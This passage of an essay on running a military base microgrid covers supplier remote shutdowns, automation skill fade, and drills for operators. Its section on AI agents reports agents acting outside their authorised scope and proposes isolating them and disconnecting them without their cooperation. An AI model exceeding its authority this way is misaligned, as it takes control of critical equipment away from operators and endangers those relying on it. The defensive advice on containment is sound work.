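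Some supplier limits protect people. Deye's reason for its check was that uncertified inverters could be dangerous, a fair concern for equipment that can start a fire. A company that refuses to let its language model make safety decisions is doing what the American and Australian agencies advised in December 2025. A supplier's refusal can also stop a customer from doing something reckless, but when the state owns the software completely, no outside supplier can refuse.

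These reasons justify warnings, updates, refusing to sell and even ending support, but they are much weaker reasons to stop equipment that is already supplying a hospital. If the inverter might catch fire, the supplier should tell the operator at once and let her decide whether to move the patients before shutting it down. In the meantime, local protection such as a temperature cut-out can deal with the fire risk without approval from a server. For maintenance, CISA recommends that vendors have no permanent remote connection. The operator should open the connection for a limited time and close it afterwards.

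### AI agents that exceed their authority

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their AI agents acted outside their authorised scope. A base therefore shouldn't rely on an instruction such as "do not operate the hospital breaker" to keep an agent away from that breaker.

The agent should have no account that can send the command and no network path to the breaker. If it needs grid data, it can receive the data through a one-way link. As with any override, the operator should be able to disconnect the agent without its cooperation, and someone should test this while the agent is busy. If the agent has taken over useful work, the staff must be able to do that work themselves once it is disconnected.

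### What people forget when the automation works

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why an operator may find it difficult to take over from an automated system. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may be out of practice at controlling it. The operator also has to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual.

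Bainbridge wrote about operators' knowledge of the plant's current state as well as their skill. Operators of manually run processes came in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an AI controller in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Rotating shifts make the problem worse. Suppose the base's automation needs a human takeover once every two years, and five operators share the shifts equally. Each will face a takeover about once in ten years. If better software halves the number of takeovers, that becomes once in twenty years, and some operators will retire without ever having taken over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

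Later evidence supports her in part. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. A 1998 review of skill-retention studies by Arthur and colleagues similarly found that performance faded more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

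Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach and found that the amount of practice and training predicted their precision better than total flying hours did.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors in Polish hospitals did without AI, before and after their clinics introduced AI that points out possible growths. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, and the change appeared within months. But the study was not a controlled trial, so differences in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the fall.

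No comparable measurement seems to exist for grid or microgrid operators. If they resemble the pilots, then after five quiet years the operator at the base will still know how to close a breaker. She would be more likely to struggle to decide which breaker to close and whether the remaining generator could carry the load.

### Drills

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impractical. At the base, the operator can practise ordinary setpoint changes on the real equipment, but a simulator is safer for practising a generator failure. Casner's results suggest that practice should include reasoning as well as manual tasks such as closing five breakers from a checklist. For example, the trainer could give the operator three gauge readings and a telephone report, then ask which loads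 the base can support, so that she has to work out the state of the system herself. As Bainbridge recognised, no simulator can rehearse a fault that its designer didn't imagine.

The military's black start exercises, in which staff disconnect a base from outside power, are the largest drills of this kind. They are good at revealing generators that don't start and missions that depend on a forgotten building, but they are too rare to keep anyone in practice. With roughly 500 installations and a legal minimum of 15 exercises a year across the three military departments, an average base would have one about every 33 years.

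A black start exercise may also leave manual skill untested. If the microgrid disconnects, starts its generators and sheds load automatically, the exercise can succeed while the operator only watches. The base needs a second drill with the power on but the control software unavailable. For four hours, staff would switch the breakers to local control, cover the screens, and run the base by radio, paper and separate gauges. This resembles what the Ukrainian crews faced and puts the hospital at much less risk than a real outage. SANS and E-ISAC also recommend rehearsing the step before that, cutting remote access and safely separating the control system from other networks.

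The trainer should time these drills. In the hot bearing example, the operator had 11 minutes to spare with a working screen. If a drill shows that she needs 15 minutes longer without the screen, the generator would trip before she finished, so the base needs a closer control or another person on shift.

Surprise makes a drill more realistic and more dangerous. In April 2019 Fort Bragg, an Army base in North Carolina, cut its own power without warning for about twelve hours to see how people would react, and afterwards apologised to residents. With a month's notice, a manager can refuel every generator and put the best operator on duty, so the base learns little about how it would cope on an ordinary night. A base could tell the hospital and families which week to expect the drill without telling the operators.
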